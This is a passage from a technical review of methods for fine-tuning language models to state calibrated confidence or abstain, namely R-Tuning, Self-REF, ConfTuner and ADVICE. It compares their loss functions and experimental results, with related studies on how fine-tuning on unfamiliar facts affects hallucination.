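$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(u \mid q, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log P(u \mid q).$$

The first term of R-Tuning's loss is the ordinary loss on the answer, so it trains the model on every correct answer, including those the model couldn't give beforehand. The statement of doubt has a separate term, so it can become more likely without making the answer less likely. In R-Tuning-R, the statement of doubt takes the answer's place, so the two compete for probability. If the model gives statements of ignorance a probability of 70%, all possible answers together have 30%. Both methods are joint training, but replacement makes the answer and the doubt more dependent on each other.

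One weakness of R-Tuning is that every answer in its training text is correct, even those followed by "I am unsure". The model can learn which questions to mark as unsure, but it is not trained to tell its own wrong answers from its right ones. A developer can avoid this by attaching the confidence labels to the model's own answers.

Later papers don't always use the names this way. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for instance, uses "R-tuning" for training on refusals such as "I don't know", so a result reported for R-Tuning may come from either version.

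### The experiments of 2023

Zhang and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were current in 2023 but are now very old. They trained each model for one pass over 5,575 questions from ParaRel or 2,448 from MMLU. They left about half the subjects in each dataset out of training so they could test the models on both familiar and new subjects.

The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and correct answers. Each cell gives R-Tuning's average precision first and ordinary fine-tuning's second.

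| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects as in training | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, same subjects as in training | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning scores higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but in six of those the gain is less than one point. The three large gains are all for LLaMA-13B. In two of those three comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning gave the 13B model a lower score than the 7B model. On familiar MMLU subjects, the 13B model was right more often (43.0% against 33.3%), but its confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Zhang and colleagues take the larger gains at 13B as a sign that R-Tuning works better at larger scale. With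 only one large model and no measure of variation between training runs, the gains could also be peculiar to those runs.

The two methods also compute confidence differently. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the probability of the answer, while R-Tuning combines that probability with the probability of "sure". A higher score could therefore come from better answers, from a better ranking by answer probability, or from the statement of certainty.

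Training on a mixture of five datasets gave equally uneven results. R-Tuning scored higher in 12 of 18 comparisons. It raised scores by 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA but lowered LLaMA-7B's scores by about 10 points on both MMLU and WiCE, a set of claims to check against evidence.

### What replacement costs

R-Tuning-R is easier to judge because it either answers or abstains. On familiar ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-7B trained with R-Tuning-R answered 44.1% of the questions and got 86.0% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 63.7% right. Over all questions, R-Tuning-R therefore gave right answers to 38% (44.1% × 86.0%) and wrong answers to 6%. Per 100 questions, that is 30 fewer wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning, but also 26 fewer right ones.

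The next table gives the same calculation for the two larger models, with right answers first and wrong answers second, as percentages of all questions.

| Test questions | LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning-R | LLaMA-7B, ordinary | LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning-R | LLaMA-13B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 38 / 6 | 64 / 36 | 38 / 6 | 67 / 33 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 20 / 9 | 43 / 57 | 23 / 7 | 42 / 58 |
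| MMLU, same subjects | 4 / 5 | 33 / 67 | 24 / 18 | 43 / 57 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 7 / 6 | 39 / 61 | 33 / 16 | 51 / 49 |

LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of the questions on familiar MMLU subjects. Much of the reason is probably that the original model could answer so few MMLU questions that perhaps three quarters of the training targets were statements of ignorance.

R-Tuning-R had learned, though, to pick out questions that the original LLaMA-7B could already answer. R-Tuning-R answered 44.1% of the ParaRel questions, and the original model had been right on 72% of those, compared with 38% of all the questions.

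However, a cut-off on the ordinary model's confidence would have picked them out even better. The model's average precision on familiar ParaRel subjects was 93.3. If its accuracy never rises as its confidence falls, that score means at least 89% of its most confident 44.1% of answers were right, compared with 86.0% for R-Tuning-R. The developer would also keep the remaining answers and could move the cut-off later. But for LLaMA-13B on new ParaRel subjects, the ordinary model's average precision was only 64.1, which is too low to guarantee the same advantage. A cut-off also needs access to token probabilities, whereas a user can read "It is not known" directly.

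Replacement looks strongest on questions that have no answer, such as those about invented animals. On three sets of such questions, R-Tuning-R refused to answer 98% to 100% of them, and R-Tuning expressed doubt on 87% to 99%. The sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues also tried training on half the data with the replacement method, then switching to a loss that takes the smaller of the losses on the correct answer and on the statement of ignorance. The model then learns whichever of the two it already gives the higher probability, so no question needs a fixed label. For LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel subjects, correct answers rose from 38.3% to 42.5% of all questions, and wrong answers barely increased. On new subjects, correct answers rose from 23% to 34%, but wrong answers rose from 7% to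 22%.

### A direct comparison

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares putting a special "I don't know" token after the answer, before it, and in its place. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and three sets of questions: HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science). Adding the token after the answer gave the best overall results and preserved performance on answerable questions better than replacing the answer did. When the token comes first, the model must decide whether to generate it before writing any of the answer. The probability of a token at the end stays near zero until the answer is nearly complete, so the whole answer can influence the decision. Users can also block the token and get ordinary answers.

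A model that keeps its answer and adds a statement of doubt can still express doubt too often. When the same study trained the model by R-Tuning, with the special token as the statement of doubt, the model put the token after half of its right answers on HaluEval, 75% on MedQA and 44% on SciQ. It also marked 71% of its right answers as unsure on SelfAware, one of the sets with unanswerable questions that Zhang and colleagues had used. Their refusal rates do not show how many right answers were marked this way, and the 71% comes from a different model and different training data.

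The study's own method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, uses stricter labels. It adds the token only if the model answers the question wrong in all five attempts, which cut the share of right answers with a token to 22%, 42% and 8%. The method also weights each training example, from one sixth for questions the model never got right to one for those it always got right. With the weights, the shares fell further, to 11%, 22% and 4%.

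The weights probably work in part by making the token effectively rarer in training. On HaluEval, 48% of the training questions get the token, but they carry only about 19% of the total weight. The next-token loss fits the model's stated doubt to how often the label appears, so giving uncertain examples less weight has much the same effect as using fewer of them.

### Does learning both together improve both?

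Zhang and colleagues argue that R-Tuning does more than add a useful warning, because learning answers and uncertainty together improves both. They suggest that a model has to build information about its confidence into its internal representation to predict "sure" or "unsure", and that this also helps it answer the easier questions. If so, this would be a good argument for joint training.

To support the claim, they compared R-Tuning-U, the variant with labels based on disagreement among ten answers, with a baseline they call Vanilla-C. Vanilla-C is an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answers each test question ten times. Its final answer is the most common of the ten, and its confidence is the share that agree with that answer. R-Tuning-U had higher average precision and lower ECE in all twelve comparisons. For LLaMA-7B on familiar ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning-U had an average precision of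 94.4 and an ECE of 0.057, compared with 87.9 and 0.250 for Vanilla-C.

Vanilla-C is a weak baseline, however. Using the probability of a single answer as the confidence measure gave the same kind of model a score of 93.3 on those questions, and it did better than Vanilla-C in eight of the twelve comparisons. Most of the gap between 94.4 and 87.9 therefore comes from how Vanilla-C measures confidence. Vanilla-C probably does worse partly because agreement among ten answers can take only ten values, so many right and wrong answers tie.

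The evidence for gains in accuracy is stronger. R-Tuning-U was right more often than Vanilla-C in at least ten of the twelve comparisons, and more often than the ordinary model with a single answer in at least eight. The gains were clearest for LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 41.9% on familiar subjects and from 38.6% to 45.9% on new ones.

R-Tuning-U's accuracy gains may not come from learning uncertainty, because the method also adds words to every training example. If the loss is averaged over all the words it includes, the answer makes up a smaller share of it, which changes how strongly the model fits the answers. A good control would add "I am sure" and "I am unsure" at random. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the labels could not be the reason. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

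In a further comparison, Vanilla-U, Zhang and colleagues ranked Vanilla-C's answers by how sure R-Tuning-U was of them. For LLaMA-7B on familiar ParaRel subjects, average precision fell to 73.1. They used this test to examine whether R-Tuning-U improves predictions as well as confidence, but the answers come from another model and the ranking also no longer uses the probability of the answer. A random ranking of these answers would score about 63, so the probability of "sure" was only modestly useful by itself. R-Tuning's high average precision on ParaRel may come mostly from answer probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning also provides.

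*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests the effect on answers with better controls. It compares models trained with and without the "I don't know" token but with the same example weights, and it counts an answer as right whether or not the token follows it.

| Model | HaluEval, without / with token | MedQA, without / with token | SciQ, without / with token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% / 29.8% | 21.1% / 18.5% | 65.9% / 62.6% |
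| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6% / 29.8% | 21.3% / 17.8% | 71.8% / 72.4% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six cases, by 2.2 points on average for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. These differences are small, and another training run might change some of them. But they suggest that learning to express doubt slightly reduces accuracy rather than improving it, even when every training example keeps its correct answer.

### What unfamiliar answers teach

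R-Tuning trains the model to write correct answers to questions it got wrong before fine-tuning. Whether this is harmless depends on how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects the model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each training question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

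The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. With only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on questions that the original model always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. Across all the training sets, test accuracy closely followed the line

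$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,n,$$

where $k$ and $n$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Each additional tenth of the training set that consists of learned unknown facts costs about 0.8 points.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacement, on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. With "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original answers. After 50 passes, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% with replacement, but had dropped to 38.8% with the original answers. Replacement thus kept long training from lowering accuracy on answered questions,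 but the model still got fewer questions right in total, 34% compared with 39%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. The harm also appeared, though smaller, on kinds of questions absent from training, which fits this view.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. If a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, the best it can do in supervised fine-tuning is predict how often each target answer appears among those questions. In one test with Llama 2 7B, half the unfamiliar multiple-choice training questions had B as their target and half had C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

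They then trained three models on TriviaQA:

- With the correct answer as the target for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for the unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more.
- With "I don't know" on the same number of randomly chosen questions, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

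The third model is the control that the R-Tuning experiments lack. Its training data had as many abstentions as the second model's, so the choice of which questions got abstentions must explain why the second model expresses doubt more appropriately.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) disputes that models lose knowledge because they learn a general habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the earlier effect in newer models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. They then taught the model invented facts about places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. After a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by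 at most 4 with the codes. If a habit of guessing had caused the loss, the codes should have done as much harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly damage old facts with similar internal representations.

This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings. The known facts in that experiment were ones the original model always got right, so the experiment measures what the model forgets, not how it responds to questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning can both overwrite old facts and teach a default response to unfamiliar questions.

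Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stick to What You Know* that unfamiliar facts in training answers can also weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on long answers and checked which of the factual claims in those answers the base model could already recall. Three training sets had the same 1,777 answered and 302 refused prompts but differed in their share of known claims. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

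| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

When the training answers contained only known claims, the model made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 when half the claims were unknown, but it also made 37% fewer supported claims. The number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, but the model almost stopped refusing in the test once the training answers included unknown claims. One explanation, in line with Kang and colleagues, is that the model had seen unfamiliar material followed sometimes by a refusal and sometimes by a confident answer, and learned to answer confidently. The training answers also had fewer claims on average in the sets with unknown claims, which Becker and colleagues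 did not control for.

R-Tuning avoids that particular conflict because the same example contains both the unfamiliar answer and "I am unsure". If Kang and colleagues are right, the model should by default respond to an unfamiliar question with a guess followed by a statement of doubt, which is the intended result. Users will still receive the guess if they ignore the warning or if software strips it out.

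Training on unfamiliar answers can still damage what the model already knows, but the risk depends on how long training lasts. R-Tuning makes one pass over the data, which probably ends before most of the harm occurs. Comparing R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning can't confirm this, since both train on the same unfamiliar answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* has a more useful comparison. On two of the three datasets, a model trained for three passes on only the known questions was less accurate than one trained on all the questions. Even after three passes, then, the unfamiliar answers seem to have done more good than harm.

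When training runs longer, developers can limit the damage without replacing the answers. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned just 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones. In another experiment, they penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. It learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on the known ones. Neither experiment included statements of doubt, so it isn't known whether a model trained either way would learn "I am unsure" as easily as it learned the answer format.

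## Using different tokens or examples for answers and confidence

R-Tuning attaches "I am unsure" to correct answers, so it doesn't train the model to judge its own wrong answers. For example, after training on the correct answer "Miami", the model may still answer "New York" and then have to rate its confidence in that answer.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires that, in a fair test of confidence, the confidence score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer rather than the one in the answer key. The same rule makes sense for training, but following it means putting the model's wrong answers into the training text, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to write those answers.

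Leaving out questions the model gets wrong is a poor solution. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B answered each training question ten times, and the number of right answers set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid training the model on incorrect content, the preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. This filter removed every question with no right answers, and any question with one right answer unless all ten answers differed. The model therefore saw almost no examples of very low confidence, which may be part of the reason the planned experiment gave a negative result.

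### Self-REF: a confidence token after the model's own answer

Loss masking lets a developer keep the wrong answers in the text without teaching the model to write them. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, use it in a method called Self-REF:

1. The original model answers every training question once, and a program checks each answer against the key.
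2. The program adds a new "confident" token after each right answer and a new "unconfident" token after each wrong one.
3. If wrong answers are too common, the developer keeps only a fraction of them.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on this text with the next-token loss but masks the loss on the wrong answers. The loss still covers the right answers and both kinds of confidence token.
5. In use, the model writes its answer, and a program reads the probabilities of the two tokens that could come next. The confidence score is

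$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

Suppose that the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.3 and the unconfident token after it a probability of 0.4. Without masking, the summed loss is

$$-\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.4 \approx 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12.$$

More than half of this comes from the wrong answer, and training could reduce it by making the wrong answer more likely. With masking, the loss is 0.92, and the only direct way to reduce it is to make the unconfident token more likely. Right answers therefore serve for both answer learning and confidence learning, and wrong answers for confidence learning alone. (DCPO, a reinforcement learning method, also uses token masks to keep the two apart.)

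Masking removes the wrong answer as a training target, but the answer stays in the text, so the model can still use it to choose the confidence token. Even with masking, an update that makes "unconfident" more likely can change the model's answers, because the same parameters produce both answers and confidence tokens.

Chuang and colleagues tested the mask on only one dataset, the elementary science questions in OpenbookQA, with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They sent the questions with the lowest confidence scores to the larger Llama3-70B and measured the accuracy of the combined system. Masking improved this accuracy for both small models. Since the combined accuracy depends on both the small model's answers and its confidence, the test can't show which of the two improved.

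*Post-Reasoning* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison on a different task, in which models learn to write an answer and then a justification. The researchers trained three models with and without a loss on the answer, using the same data, settings and random seeds. Each model was more accurate without this loss on all three test sets, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The experiment involved no confidence statements, but it shows that leaving answer tokens out of the loss need not reduce accuracy.

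### How leaving out wrong answers shifts confidence

The fraction of wrong answers that the developer keeps also changes the confidence that the model learns. Take 100 similar answers, of which 60 are right. If the developer keeps all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the training set has 60 confident tokens and 20 unconfident ones. The next-token loss is then lowest at a confidence of 75%, although the model is right only 60% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right and the developer keeps a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones, the learned confidence is

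$$c = \frac{p}{p + a(1-p)}.$$

This is a familiar problem in statistics. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analyse how removing examples of one class biases a classifier's probabilities, and *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* calls the resulting predictions severely biased. A developer who knows $a$ can undo the shift by solving for $p$:

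$$p = \frac{ac}{1 - c + ac}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.75$, this gives back 0.6. In principle the shift doesn't change the order of the answers by confidence, because a higher $p$ always gives a higher $c$. It therefore harms ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. A system that sends the least confident 40% of questions to a larger model would still send the same ones.

Chuang and colleagues considered ratios of unconfident to confident examples from 1:1 to 1:5. At 1:5, a model that is right 60% of the time would learn an average confidence of 83%. However, they changed the natural ratio only for Mistral-7B on OpenbookQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), so this shift in confidence can't have affected their Llama3-8B results.

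### What Self-REF achieved

The next table compares Self-REF on Llama3-8B with a simpler method, which fine-tunes the model on the task and uses the probability of its answer as the confidence. The second column shows the share of questions the small model had to pass to Llama3-70B before the combined system roughly matched Llama3-70B alone. Each cell gives the Self-REF result first.

| Questions | Share passed to Llama3-70B | ECE | Brier score |
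|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% / 90% | 0.040 / 0.081 | 0.320 / 0.206 |
| OpenbookQA | 49% / 70% | 0.090 / 0.095 | 0.254 / 0.238 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% / 70% | 0.019 / 0.055 | 0.400 / 0.256 |
| MedQA | 40% / 80% | 0.066 / 0.059 | 0.278 / 0.265 |

Self-REF passed fewer questions to the larger model in all four rows and had the lower ECE in three, but its Brier score was worse in all four. The calibration figures are also hard to reconcile. An answer with perfectly calibrated confidence $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. With ten equal confidence groups, an ECE of 0.019 can't occur with a Brier score of 0.400. Chuang and colleagues may have used very few groups, or a version of the Brier score that sums over several outcomes. Several other methods they tested have similarly odd pairs of scores. The routing results are therefore better evidence for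 Self-REF, though better answers from the small model can also reduce the share of questions passed on.

The combined system sometimes did better than Llama3-70B alone. Chuang and colleagues suggest that Self-REF may have taught the small model new facts, but that seems unlikely, since the loss covers only answers that the model already got right. It is more plausible, as they also suggest, that the two models make different mistakes, so choosing well between them can give better results than using either alone.

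One test of abstention removed the correct option from half of the questions. Self-REF was better than the other methods at giving those questions low confidence, although its training included no such examples. It transferred less well to new subjects. Llama3-8B had to pass on 70% of MMLU questions after training on OpenbookQA, compared with 39% after training on MMLU itself. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 75% and 70%.

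Developers can also train answers and confidence on entirely separate examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven benchmark tasks and on self-evaluation versions of the same tasks. For mathematics and trivia, it used the model's own correct outputs as the answering examples, to disturb the model's style and abilities as little as possible. Supervised fine-tuning produced an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. These are strong results, but the model had been trained on all seven tasks.

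### ConfTuner: a Brier loss on the confidence tokens

A user who can see only the text gets just two levels of confidence from Self-REF. *ConfTuner* trains the model to write a percentage instead. The model answers a question and starts its confidence statement, and a program reads the probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_{100}$ that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to 100, rescaled to add up to one. The loss is the average Brier loss over those numbers:

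$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08.

The Brier score is strictly proper, so if 60% of many similar answers are right, the expected loss is lowest, at 0.24, when the model states 60%. Nobody has to set that target for each answer in advance. One right-or-wrong check per question is enough, because training averages over similar questions. The method still needs an answer key or a judge to supply $y$, but it doesn't need ten samples per question or the average accuracy on a type of question, which Lin and colleagues used as their target.

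ConfTuner's loss also favors different token probabilities from Self-REF's next-token loss. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the confident token a probability of 60%, while ConfTuner's loss is lowest when the model gives "60" a probability of 100%. Splitting the probability evenly between "50" and "70" would raise ConfTuner's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.25. A model that minimizes this loss therefore writes the chance that its answer is right, which the user can read without seeing token probabilities.

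The experiments trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer per question. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets, before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 / 0.108 | 0.592 / 0.674 | 59.8% / 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 / 0.287 | 0.616 / 0.686 | 56.7% / 56.1% |
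| Ministral-8B | 0.439 / 0.188 | 0.522 / 0.681 | 53.9% / 53.3% |

ECE improved for every model, but Qwen's remained high. When the models were trained and tested on HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A proper scoring rule determines where the lowest loss lies, but a short training run may stop well before reaching it. The training questions also matter, since Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 when it was trained on GSM8K instead.

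Llama already had much of its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones before training. When a prompt asked the untrained model whether its answer was correct, the probability it gave to "true" had an average AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.674 for ConfTuner. However, the ECE of that probability was 0.343, so ConfTuner mainly improved calibration.

ConfTuner's Brier loss treats the answer as fixed text, so it doesn't reward the model for giving answers that are certain to be wrong. It was the only loss used for Qwen and Ministral. Llama's training added an ordinary next-token loss because without it the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. Accuracy still fell in 12 of 15 comparisons. Most of the drops were small, but on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, accuracy fell by three to six points for all three models. A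 separate loss for confidence therefore limits the effect on answers but doesn't remove it. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reports a similar result for confidence training meant to shorten a model's reasoning, with Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy staying within a few points of the original model's.

### When stated confidence ignores the answer

Separate training is meant to prevent a model's answers from changing as it learns to state its confidence, but the confidence should still depend on the answer. If a model says 90% whatever answer it gives to a question, the number reflects at best how hard the question is, not how likely that particular answer is to be correct.

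Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that ordinary chat models come close to this, and that it is a main cause of their overconfidence. They paired each question with different possible answers, up to 30 of the model's own for TriviaQA and the four options for multiple-choice questions. For each pair of answers, they compared the model's probabilities over the possible confidence statements, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

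$$D(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they don't overlap. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, most values were close to 0.

This test exaggerates the problem for two reasons. First, Seo and colleagues count distributions as similar if the divergence is at most 0.1. But if a model says "high" 90% of the time after one answer and 55% after another, and "low" otherwise, the divergence is only 0.08. Second, many of the pairs consist of two wrong answers, which should get the same low confidence. With four options, three of the six pairs are of this kind.

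In a second, more convincing test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the untrained models still stated high confidence. The models seem to have done so almost regardless of both question and answer. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 on every dataset, and it would have been higher if they had instead been rating the question's difficulty well.

The ADVICE training method starts from 4,000 TriviaQA questions and keeps those that the model answers correctly when it always picks the most likely token. For each of these, the researchers sampled a wrong answer from the same model, which left about 1,000 to 2,000 questions with one right and one wrong answer each. The training adds up four losses. The first is the next-token loss on the right answer only, so the wrong answer is never a target, as in Self-REF. The others act on the confidence statements:

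$$\max(0,\ 0.6 - D), \qquad \max(0,\ 1 - (\mu_r - \mu_w)), \qquad |1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)|,$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the confidence distributions after the right and the wrong answer, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the average confidences. The divergence loss makes the two distributions differ, the middle loss makes the right answer's confidence the higher one, and the last keeps the two averages centred on one half. With average confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the last two losses are 0.8 and 0.6. Both are zero at 1 and 0.

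Every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the model can't predict the label from the question alone and has to use the answer. However, the training data no longer reflect how often the model is right. The wrong answers are also unusual, because the model's most likely answer to each of these questions was correct. The model is therefore not trained on the errors it usually makes, which are the ones users will mostly see.

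The table gives ECE first and AUROC second, averaged over two ways of stating confidence (letters and digits).

| Model and questions | Untrained | ConfTuner | ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 / 0.56 | 0.052 / 0.66 | 0.104 / 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.269 / 0.51 | 0.139 / 0.58 | 0.086 / 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 0.538 / 0.51 | 0.286 / 0.54 | 0.230 / 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 / 0.52 | 0.081 / 0.80 | 0.145 / 0.75 |
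| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.353 / 0.52 | 0.360 / 0.71 | 0.287 / 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA | 0.518 / 0.52 | 0.248 / 0.63 | 0.356 / 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 / 0.53 | 0.057 / 0.83 | 0.062 / 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.210 / 0.50 | 0.110 / 0.76 | 0.056 / 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 0.391 / 0.51 | 0.184 / 0.71 | 0.119 / 0.58 |

ADVICE improved on the untrained model in every row. Seo and colleagues say that it beat ConfTuner in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA (logic questions), counting two further measures, but their published figures support only 16. Eight of those 16 are for Llama, where they used a ready-made ConfTuner model trained on HotpotQA. For Mistral and Gemma, they trained ConfTuner on their own data, and ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in all six rows, while each method had the lower ECE in three. Special losses for answer dependence are therefore not clearly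 better than a plain Brier loss. Training with both methods gave a lower ECE than ConfTuner alone in seven of nine rows, but a higher AUROC in only four.

Used alone, the loss on right answers did not improve calibration. It left Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA at 0.230, slightly worse than before training. But it may have helped preserve accuracy. After full ADVICE training, accuracy rose by up to about three points in most tests of Gemma and Llama and never fell by more than half a point. In a repeat of the padding test, the trained models' confidence dropped sharply, as it should.

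### How much the answer matters in other models

Other experiments contradict the claim that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took questions on which Gemma 3 27B had stated high confidence and replaced the model's internal representation of the answer tokens with an average over other questions. The stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They also copied the model's internal state just after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. They conclude that the model rates its answer as soon as it has written it, then retrieves that rating when prompted for it.

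The two groups removed the answer in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their models also differed. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 before any confidence training, so its confidence already carried information about whether its answers were correct. The confidence of the smaller models in the ADVICE experiments carried almost no such information before training, so little could be lost.

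Confidence can also depend on the answer without depending on whether it is true. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) replaced wrong answers from two three-billion-parameter models with the correct ones. The models' confidence rose on some questions and changed little on others, but on some it dropped sharply. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly concludes that stated confidence follows how committed a model is to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. So besides making confidence depend on the answer, training has to include wrong answers to which the model is committed. Self-REF and ConfTuner provide such examples, while ADVICE mostly leaves them out.

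Even after training, much of the information a model uses to set its confidence may come from the question. The trained Llama in *ConfTuner* had an average AUROC of 0.674 when it answered before stating its confidence, and 0.643 when it stated its confidence first. The untrained model, answering first, scored 0.592. About three fifths of the improvement therefore remained without a written answer, though the model may already have computed one internally. Calibration worsened more, with ECE rising from 0.108 to 0.177 when confidence came first.

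### Whose answer the label describes

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option of a multiple-choice question either in the model's own turn of a conversation or in the user's. On average, six models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher when the same answer was in their own turn rather than the user's. When they used phrases from "very low" to "very high" instead of percentages, the gap was 27 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 and 22 points. Only one option can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals were about 198% to 315% for answers in the model's own turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

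Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it, which improved calibration without any training. However, lowering confidence improves the ECE of almost any overconfident model. They did not report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is a reason to put the answer in the same place during confidence learning as in use.

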